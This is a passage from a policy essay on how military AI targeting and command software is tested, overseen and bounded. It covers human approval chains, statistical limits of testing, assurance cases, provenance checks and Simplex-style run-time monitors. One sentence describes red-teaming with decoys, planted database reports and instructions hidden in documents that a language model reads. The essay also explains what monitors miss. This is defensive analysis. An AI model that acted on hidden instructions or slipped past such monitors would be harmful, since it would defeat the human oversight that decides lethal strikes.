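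If the target is a building, waiting usually does almost no harm, and a review that takes three days can still be worth doing. The people or missiles inside may leave, though, and a commander may want to hit many buildings on the first night, before the enemy disperses. The argument for deciding quickly is still much weaker for buildings than for launchers. The published totals for the Iran campaign don't separate the two, so they don't show how many of the 13,000 targets needed a fast decision.

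Delay in defending against drones clearly leads to deaths. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and lawyers should review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. Requiring explanations for rejections makes sense if the old process was too cautious, but it also gives a hesitant reviewer a reason to approve.

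### Human error and machine reading

Supporters are right that people often make bad targeting decisions without software. On 29 August 2021, American analysts used drones to follow a white car in Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had hours rather than seconds to assess the target, and no language model misled them. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that automating the identification and tracking of targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. It could if the software errs less often than people do under the same conditions, and establishing that requires measuring both.

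The claim about data is easier to accept. The April doctrine describes algorithms that take in and analyse intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity" and compare reports from several sensors to see whether they agree. Some targeting experts hope to use this capacity to check targets as well as find them. According to NDTV, one idea is to compare each target automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. No staff could do this by hand for thousands of entries in a few days, and it might have caught the outdated record behind the Minab strike. Even someone who rejects the rest of the argument could support this use of software, because a false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes to check. Its value would depend on how many real errors it found and on whether analysts kept investigating its alarms after the first hundred proved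 false.

### What a person approves

Approving a planned target involves a series of judgements, usually by different people. Only the 2018 edition of the joint targeting doctrine is public, so the details may have changed, but the main steps are well established.

Intelligence analysts first vet the target by examining the evidence for what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Analysts from other agencies can object. The command's staff then considers whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when the military may use force. In the example of the launcher beside a warehouse, someone should ask during vetting whether the vehicle is a launcher and whether anyone lives in the warehouse.

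The staff then estimates collateral damage, using a standard method for predicting harm to civilians. It works out how far the proposed weapon's effects would reach and looks for civilian buildings inside that area. If there are any, it considers a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack. If people would still be in danger, it estimates how many might die, using assumptions about how many people occupy each type of building by day and by night. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision. The method depends on the earlier identification being correct. If a database lists a school as a factory, the staff will estimate deaths using the occupancy assumed for a factory.

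A military lawyer then advises on whether the object is a lawful target, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. The commander makes the decision and can reject this advice. Under the April doctrine, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

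When a target appears during an operation, the same questions arise, but the staff may have only minutes to answer them, and one person may answer several. Human approval of a strike can therefore mean anything from four specialists spending a week on the target to one officer pressing a button after reading a summary.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much scrutiny is enough. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, noted that the 2023 revision kept the phrase. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that the judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

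The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets stricter requirements for the weapon itself. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the technology and its data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". A system that changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again.

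These rules cover a missile that picks its own target, but they probably don't cover software like Maven that only recommends one. The officer's judgement is supposed to compensate for that gap, yet the directive doesn't guarantee the officer an explanation of how the software reached its recommendation. Even if the retesting rule did apply to advisory software, it would be hard to follow with new models arriving every 30 days.

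To close this gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive also cover software that commands weapons and directs force. But its definition still refers to selecting and engaging targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so it might not cover a system that waits for an operator's click. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing categories.

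The directive may be about to change anyway. The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been made public by late October. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest available, but a newer one may exist. The Pentagon must by law tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days, but it could withhold the text from the public, as it did with its April targeting doctrine.

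### When no person is fast enough

In some situations a person has no time to approve each shot, and most governments accept automatic missile defence for that reason. A sea-skimming missile that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 30 seconds at three times that speed. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy uses as a last defence, has a range of only a kilometre or two, so it has about five seconds to stop the slower missile. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for and tracks objects, identifies threats by their speed and course, and fires. The crew can stop it but does not approve each burst.

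The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts such systems from senior review if an operator supervises them, they target objects such as missiles, and they defend a place or vehicle with people in it against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. An earlier edition contained a similar permission and explicitly barred these systems from selecting humans as targets. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing and appropriate human judgement still apply. The crew exercises that judgement when it decides to switch the system on.

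Missile defence also avoids some of the problems that make other command outputs hard to check. A radar can measure a missile's speed and course directly, but no sensor can tell whether a man belongs to a militia. Testers can launch hundreds of drones and dummy missiles on a test range and record how the system responds. A mistake usually just wastes ammunition, although Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The incoming missile sets the time limit, and the ship may sink if nobody fires. The success of Phalanx is therefore poor evidence for automating decisions that lack these features.

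In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time a president has to detect an attack, decide and give orders. An enemy that believed it could kill the leadership before any order went out might be tempted to try. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses the president had chosen beforehand. The title refers to a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead.

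The proposal is more coherent than its title suggests, because a deterrent can prevent an attack without ever firing. But it creates a new way to start a nuclear war. Let *d* be the reduction in the yearly chance of an attack and *f* the yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm. If the two wars would be equally bad, the system is worth having only when *d* is greater than *f*. Suppose the yearly chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000. Even a perfect deterrent could not reduce it by more than that, so *f* would have to be below one in 1,000. By the calculation used earlier for error rates, establishing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch.

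The United States also has missile submarines at sea that an enemy would struggle to find, so its ability to retaliate doesn't depend on firing within minutes. The submarines would still need an order from someone, which is a reason for better communications and a clear succession of command. Both carry less risk of an accidental war than automating the decision. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly supported military AI, publicly rejected Lowther and McGiffin's proposal within weeks.

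### Whether approval is a formality

The main objection to the ordinary version of this view is that approval means little if the person approving can't check the decision. An officer who approves every plausible proposal will also approve the plausible mistakes. The officer's signature shows who is responsible, which matters to a court, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong strikes. The April doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" is a partial concession to this objection, but the warning helps only if the people overseeing the system can find its errors.

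Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon has not built the oversight its policies assume. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but it can't show how common they are because it covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage.

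Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that in September, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons accused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies of putting speed before governance. The senators cited a report that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed intelligence containing false information from an AI system, which led to a military interdiction that was later aborted. The material they released doesn't independently confirm this. If it happened, the case supports both sides, because the false information led to an operation, but something stopped the operation before it was complete.

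Defenders of the present system reply that a deliberate target, which planners prepare in advance, goes through several independent human reviews. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of errors get past all three. Few single checks catch that many errors, and the reviewers don't have to understand the software's reasoning.

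The 0.8 percent figure assumes that the three reviewers miss errors independently. If half of the errors come from a shared database that all three trust, those errors get through every time, and the share of all errors that survives rises to just over 50 percent. Something similar happened in May 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. American officials later explained that the target had passed reviews at more than one headquarters. The reviewers had checked it against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

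The reviewers also check different things. Of the steps described above, only vetting is mainly about identifying the object. The lawyer and the collateral damage specialist may both do their jobs well on a target that the analysts have misidentified. A defender can fairly answer that these specialists sometimes notice a mistake outside their own task, as when someone looking for nearby civilian buildings sees a playground. To notice such mistakes, they need a recent image and enough time to look at it.

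The reply conflicts with the argument from speed because reviews take time. A bunker listed as a target before the war can go through every review without any loss, provided that someone looks again before the strike. A launcher that the software found 20 minutes ago can't, and the case for fast software is strongest for such targets.

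## The case for testing the system in place of checking each output

Supporters of testing the system argue that if an analyst can't judge whether a single output is right, the armed force should find out how often such outputs are right and use that to decide when to rely on them. Testers do most of this work before a war, when a trial can take a week and mistakes don't kill anyone. Pilots already trust flight-control computers without recalculating each movement, because engineers have examined the design, tested the software and recorded its failures.

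Many test engineers hold this view, and Probasco and colleagues, most of them at Georgetown University, apply much of it to command software. They still want people to exercise judgement in battle, and testing helps those people decide when to trust the software. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) call this indirect control, as distinct from the direct control of an operator who can override the machine. They quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation said that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement in how they automate a task.

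### Permitted use and hazards

Testers first need a specific description of what the system is for, such as "marks four named types of launcher in daylight satellite images of open desert" rather than "finds missile launchers". They can then collect suitable images, and a commander can see whether tonight's mission falls within the tested conditions. Probasco and colleagues contrast a tool that works out which areas a sniper could see from a given point with the all-purpose "battle buddy" in some vendors' demonstrations, which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles.

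The permitted use has to specify places and conditions as well as tasks. A model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape is different. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to treat permission to use such software much like rules of engagement, widening or withdrawing it as conditions change. If the enemy moved its launchers from the desert into a forest, commanders would suspend permission until someone had tested the software on forests.

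The next step is to list hazards, the circumstances likely to lead to serious harm. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe an established method in which engineers ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, they suggest adding questions such as whether the output "is a lie". If the launcher's location arrives late, the missile hits empty ground or another vehicle that has since parked there. If the software misses a launcher, an analyst may assume that the unmarked area is safe.

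Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a system can fail even though every part works as intended. The vision model may correctly locate a launcher at ten o'clock and the recommendation software may correctly choose the nearest aircraft, but by the time the aircraft arrives, a bus is in the same spot. Designers could make target locations expire after a few minutes. That creates a new hazard, since a wrong clock could delete locations that are still correct, so the engineers have to review the hazards again.

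Machine learning makes it harder to say what counts as correct. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, explains that engineers normally compare software with an explicit specification. A trained model has no such specification, because its behaviour comes from examples. Engineers can still set firm limits, for example that the software must never propose anything on the "no strike" list. They can sometimes prove that the software obeys these limits, but it could still propose a school that is missing from the list.

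### Trials, attacks and operators

Testers can then run trials in simulation, on recorded data and in exercises. To estimate an error rate, they have to draw the trials at random from the mix of inputs the system will meet in use, which engineers call the operational profile. If 30 percent of wartime images will be hazy, about 30 percent of the test images should be too. The testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each output was right, which is easy when they have parked a mock launcher on a range themselves but close to impossible when the system forecasts what an enemy general intends.

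The profile is also hard to estimate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists learning it accurately from sparse data as an inherent difficulty when inputs can vary in so many ways. Testers can count how often the sky was hazy last year, but there are far too many combinations of haze, shadow, camouflage and camera angle to count.

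Simulations are cheap enough to run thousands of times. Field exercises are expensive but include things that programmers leave out, such as mud, tired operators and broken radio links. Testers can use a few exercises to check the simulation. If a model detects 95 percent of launchers in simulated scenes but only 80 percent when soldiers stage the same scenes outdoors, the other simulated results are probably too optimistic as well.

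A separate team should then attack the system as an enemy would. It can try decoys and unfamiliar camouflage netting, plant false reports in the database, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. Because the team looks for the worst inputs it can find, ten successes in 100 attacks would not mean that the system errs 10 percent of the time in ordinary use. But an enemy who discovered one of those ten attacks could use it repeatedly.

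Operators also need to be tested with the software, since an armed force will rely on both together. Testers can plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the operators act on. Kroll and Berzins warn that supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because of confusing displays, too many alarms or lack of practice, so designers shouldn't assume that adding a person solves the problem. Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators qualify through study and practice, with examinations for software involved in lethal decisions. They also want commanders to certify whole units, frequently or even continuously. A unit can get worse at using the same software if half of its experienced staff leave.

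### Assurance cases and fielding

Engineers put this evidence into an assurance case, a reasoned argument that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that fewer than 1 percent of the objects the software proposes as launchers in open desert by day are something else. Engineers then need evidence for each supporting claim, such as that the test images resembled those in the field, that the testers labelled them correctly, and that the fielded version is the one they tested.

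An assurance case makes it easier to see when the test results stop applying. If sandstorms begin and the testers had no images of them, one of the supporting claims fails and the commander can no longer rely on the 1 percent figure. But a long assurance case can give false comfort, especially if the people who wrote it want the system approved, so Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge the argument. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that assurance cases for AI were still ad hoc.

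Testing continues after a system is fielded, because the enemy, the terrain and the staff all change. Units should log outputs and compare them with what they later learn about the targets. Bloomfield and Rushby point to commercial aviation, where airlines promptly report incidents, investigators study them, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This approach works only if someone notices the failures, which is often harder after a strike than after an aircraft accident. Probasco and colleagues propose that each unit have an AI safety officer, who would document harms and pass on warnings.

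Finally, testers have to repeat the relevant tests after every update to the software, because the results describe the version they tested.

### How much a clean record establishes

The number of trials limits how low an error rate testers can claim. The formula used earlier, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives the 95 percent upper bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with *n* trials without an error. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

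After 300 trials without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10 wrong outputs in every 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The table applies this bound to a campaign with 13,000 targets, about as many as in the Iran campaign.

| Clean trials | Highest error rate at 95 percent confidence | Wrong outputs among 13,000 at that rate |
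|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.01 |

With one error in *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 474 trials to support the same claim of 1 percent. They can't repair the fault, delete the error and keep the other 299 results as a clean record, because the repaired software is a new version.

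The bound also gives the number of trials a decision needs. Substituting 3/*n* for *p* in the test for justified dependence, *p* × *C* < *L*, gives *n* > 3*C*/*L*. If the loss from an error is 100 times the average loss from the existing method, about 300 error-free trials are enough. An armed force could run that many for software that sorts drone video. If a false attack warning could start a nuclear war, *C* might be a million times *L*, and testers would need 3 million error-free trials. At one trial a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years.

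### Why testing alone can't establish very low error rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone used neural networks in command. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this standard would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

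Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the same rate. For one program, testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last fault they had to remove before it was good enough.

Butler and Finelli describe a partial exception that matters for command: software that receives few inputs in use but can be run very quickly in testing is much easier to test. If it receives one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, reaching the same standard would take about 1.3 years instead of a million. This may not help with planning software that a commander consults once a day, because testers also have to know whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A second calculation can supply the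 right answer for a missile's path, but experts might debate a single trial of a battle plan for hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failure and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000.

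Littlewood and Strigini also analysed test data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After 130 failures, the figures were 74,364 and 1,054, so an almost 12-fold increase in total running time had brought a less than fourfold increase in the estimated mean time to the next failure. This pattern is common because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rare ones take much longer to find. Repairs can also introduce faults, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where another repair is as likely to do harm as good.

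Airliners are safe enough to fly because engineers examine the design and the code as well as running tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence. If the examination leaves engineers 95 percent confident that the software has no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect about 10*n* more. They can field a few copies first and use their record to justify wider use.

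This is much harder with a neural network. Nobody can read its parameters and become 95 percent confident that it has no faults, so the evidence must come almost entirely from the trials. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the network as little as possible and putting simpler safeguards around it. An armed force that tests a vision model 3,000 times without a failure has good evidence for an error rate below one in 1,000 under the test conditions, but it can't extend that evidence tenfold as an aircraft maker might.

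Many military tasks don't need software as reliable as aviation's. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because sophisticated technology also protects its users from the enemy. Another option is to design the system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear power industry, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needs separate protection against the remaining risk. An armed force could adopt the same rule and refuse to let any decision depend on software being more reliable than that, whatever the vendor claimed.

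### Parnas and missile defence

The best-known dispute over testing command software began in 1985. President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon asked a panel of computer scientists what problems they would have to solve to make it work. David Parnas, a software engineer who had helped develop programs for Navy aircraft, submitted a set of essays when he resigned from the panel. In the published version, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgements.

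Parnas argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software. It would have to tell warheads from decoys designed by an enemy who could change them at any time. Large programs almost always have serious errors in their first real use, and engineers make them dependable by correcting those errors over years of service. This software's first real use would be during a nuclear attack, which would be over before anyone could correct the errors. Tests beforehand couldn't reproduce an attack by thousands of missiles. Bowyer (2002), in a teaching case on the dispute, describes Parnas as claiming that the task was impossible in principle.

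The software might have worked, but leaders who trusted it and took greater risks in a crisis would have done so without adequate evidence.

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a proof applies only to a formal description of a program and its surroundings. Engineers could prove that the software handled every decoy in the description, and it could still fail against one that nobody had thought of.

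A better reply is that engineers can choose to build a system that is easier to test. Advisers to the programme proposed a looser design in which groups of weapons could fight without close central coordination. Testers could then examine one group at a time, and a fault in one would be less likely to disable the others. An unfamiliar decoy might still fool all of them. Johnson and Butler make the general case for such designs in *Design for Validation*, arguing that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact, and only in simple ways. In one experimental F-16, most of the anomalies came from complexity that the designers had added.

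Engineers can also narrow the task. The United States never built Reagan's shield, but it later built a defence against a small number of long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. Testers can launch one or two missiles at such a system, though they can't be sure which decoys an enemy would use. Partial tests are useful too. If tests reveal six of a programme's ten serious faults, engineers can remove those six even though nobody can calculate the remaining chance of failure.

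Whether partial testing is good enough depends on what the armed force would do without the software. If missiles are already on their way, a defence that might fail is better than none, provided that nobody took extra risks because of it. Parnas's objection is still strong against software that recommends a nuclear launch, because partial tests would reduce the risk of a false launch by an unknown amount.

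### Models that keep changing

Frequent updates make this testing harder. The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days of its release, and a general-purpose language model does many different jobs. If staff use one for 50 kinds of task, testers need 300 error-free trials of each to support an error rate below 1 percent, or 15,000 trials in all. If each trial takes ten minutes of an expert's time, the testing takes 2,500 hours, roughly a month's work for 15 people. The Pentagon could easily afford this. Supporting an error rate below one in 1,000 would take 150 people the same month, and the next model might be released by the time they finished. These figures don't include the time needed for the attacks and the tests with operators.

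The list of 50 tasks would also be incomplete, because officers can type anything. Probasco and colleagues warn that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the software as a companion and to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on. Designers could replace the open text box with a fixed set of functions, each with its own test record, but that would remove much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. A reasonable compromise is to allow free questions for searching and drafting, where an officer can open the original report, but only tested functions for ranking targets.

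Test results from one model are weak evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini favour small changes to trusted designs, but a new language model may differ from the old one in all its parameters. They also consider how much a developer's past success shows about a new product. If nothing else is known, and all *n* earlier products met the requirement, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five updates that met the requirement, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance (about 86 percent) of meeting it, which few commanders would accept for software that selects targets.

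Testers can save some work by giving the old and new versions of the system the same 10,000 cases. If the answers differ in 200, experts can study those to judge whether the update helped or hurt. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. The cases also have to stay hidden from the vendor, because training the model on them will improve its test score more than its performance in the field.

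An armed force doesn't have to use the newest model for everything. Suppose the old version has passed 3,000 relevant trials and a new one, which is probably better, has passed 50. The evidence puts the old version's error rate at no more than about 0.1 percent and the new one's at no more than about 6 percent. A commander choosing targets should keep the old version until the new one has been tested as thoroughly, unless the old version has a security flaw that only the update fixes. Staff drafting routine letters can switch on the first day, since they will read the letters before sending them.

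## The case for checking inputs, limits and reasoning

Even a well-tested system can be wrong about the one vehicle a commander has to decide on, because test results describe average performance. Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear power stations have a similar problem with components they can't fully understand, so they check each component's inputs, limit what it can do and compare its results with those of something else. The simpler safeguards that Bloomfield and Rushby want around neural networks follow this approach. An analyst who can't tell whether a vehicle is a launcher may still be able to find out when the satellite took the picture, whether the warehouse next door is on the "no strike" list, and whether radar shows the same object.

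Each of these checks catches only certain errors. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, treats trust in a system as the product of trust in its data, processing and outputs, so if one is zero, the total is zero. On this view, even perfect software deserves no trust if its data is false.

### Where the data came from and how old they are

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes it as a verifiable audit trail. The US National Security Agency recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures in its guidance on AI data, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security*. The agency that supplies a satellite image can sign it by computing a code from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key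 can then check the code, and the check fails if even one pixel has been changed.

An enemy who broke into the network could not change the launcher's recorded location without invalidating the signature. But the enemy could put a plywood decoy where the satellite would photograph it, and the agency would sign the authentic picture. Signatures don't catch honest mistakes either, because a clerk can unknowingly sign a wrong entry.

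Provenance is more useful against double counting. In the earlier example, two intelligence documents reported the same battery of launchers because both relied on the same three image labels. If every statement listed the observations behind it, software could count the observations instead of the documents and warn the analyst that the second report added no new evidence. This doesn't help when nobody recorded the connection, as when two informants have heard the same rumour.

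The date is the simplest thing to check, provided it is the right date. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, argues that a time stamp must mark when the sensor made the observation. Data stamped only after processing look newer than they are. Similarly, a database entry saved yesterday can mislead if it rests on a ten-year-old photograph.

How long a target's recorded location stays usable depends on how fast the target can change. Monzon Baeza calculates this limit by dividing the distance within which a defender must react by the threat's highest speed. A patrol boat at 30 knots covers 100 metres in about 6.5 seconds, so a defender who must react within 100 metres can't use a position older than that. For a launcher that stays an hour on average, as in the earlier example, the chance that it is still there falls to about 80 percent after 13 minutes. Designers could set its recorded location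 to expire at that point. Records of buildings need expiry dates too, because people can turn a barracks into a school.

An old date on a target record shows only that the record may be wrong, so someone still has to check it. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that commanders in a hurry set aside built-in alerts about old records before the strike on Minab. A stricter design would withhold a target with an old record until an analyst had recorded a new observation. Unless analysts had updated the records beforehand, this would slow strikes on the first night of a war, when commanders most want to hit many fixed targets at once.

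Software can also compare incoming data with the model's training data. This can reveal distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. If the training images were clear and today's are full of dust, a simple measure of contrast could warn the staff before anyone examined a label. It would probably miss a new decoy in clear weather, because the image as a whole would look normal. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied American acquisition guidance to a hypothetical targeting system and found that the guidance only partly specified how to detect such shift, when to retrain the model and what performance to require.

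### Limits that software can enforce

A run-time monitor is a simpler, separate mechanism that watches a system in operation and blocks actions outside set limits. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three components: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. AI can fly the aircraft in any way within that block, because a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

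For the launcher, the monitor would receive a set of coordinates, a weapon and a time. It would check whether the point lies in the authorised area, whether the strike falls within the permitted hours, and whether the weapon's effects would reach anything on the no-strike list. It would block the order if any check failed. These checks need only a map, a clock and some geometry, so engineers can examine the whole program, which they can't do with a neural network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the monitor's purpose is to restrict the network's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold. It doesn't make the network itself more reliable.

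Monitors can check plans as well as single actions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a high-level command would let a car reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its budget. A military version could reject a plan in which each flight was possible on its own but the last aircraft would not have enough fuel to return.

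A monitor misses any error that stays within the limits. It would allow a strike on a school missing from the no-strike list, or on a tractor in the authorised area that had been labelled as a launcher. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a safety check is useless if it relies on a faulty picture of the world. A navigation system can predict where a weapon will land, but enforcing a rule against firing when civilians are present requires a system that can recognise civilians. If that system is another vision model, it may fail for the same reasons as the one that labelled the target.

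Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting monitors use some machine-learning outputs and derive conditions under which the original safety guarantee still holds. Some limits are difficult to write down. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that automatic control works without human judgement only if someone has defined in advance what the system may do. A hospital's boundary is easy to define, but no map can show every strike that would cause excessive harm to civilians.

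The monitor also needs something safe to do when it finds a problem. In offensive targeting it can usually withhold the strike, though this may let a real launcher escape. In early warning it has no safe option, because suppressing a true alarm could leave a country undefended and passing on a false one could start a war. The monitor can still check that the sensors are working and the messages are authentic, but a person has to decide what to do next.

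Frequent interventions would also tempt commanders to switch the monitor off. Nuclear power stations deal with this using three layers. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions start to drift, and an emergency system shuts the plant down if the others fail. The middle layer reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive. A targeting system could similarly send proposals near a boundary back to an analyst and block only those inside it.

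### Outputs that carry evidence

Developers can also make the output easier to check. This works when finding an answer is hard but verifying it is easy. An analyst might need days to search 10,000 square kilometres of satellite images for a launcher, but only a minute to examine one vehicle that software has found. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a design if the design passes a reliable independent check.

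*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a paper on the Brazilian armed forces, would require every recommendation to include a justification that can be traced to its data sources. In an illustration by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, each entry on a ranked target list includes its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage. For the launcher, the output could include the dated image, an earlier image of the same spot, the database entry and any report that contradicts the identification. An analyst could then discover that a cited report didn't exist or that it described a different vehicle.

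The analyst would be less likely to discover what the software had left out. If 400 reports mention the area and the output cites the five that support a strike, all five citations may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Designers could require a separate search for contrary evidence, but it might overlook the same reports. Citations also cannot establish whether a forecast of an enemy's intentions is correct. Balis and O'Neill expect verification to be easiest for facts such as the position of a commander's own forces.

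A conventional program can check a plan's routes, fuel and timing, and if the plan fails, the language model can try again. But the more often the model tries, the more likely the checker is to accept a bad plan. If the checker wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad plans and the model submits 50 different bad ones, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming its mistakes are independent. A staff should therefore record how many plans failed before one passed, and examine the successful plan more closely if the number is high.

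### Confidence and declining to answer

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the vehicles it labels as launchers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be launchers. Testers can check this by grouping outputs with similar confidence and counting the errors in each group.

A commander can use calibrated confidence to decide when to wait. If a correct strike is worth 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one does 10 units of harm, as in the earlier example, a strike is worthwhile only if the chance *p* that the vehicle is a launcher satisfies *p* > 10(1 − *p*), which requires a *p* above about 91 percent. Below that figure, the software could abstain and leave an analyst or another sensor to identify the vehicle.

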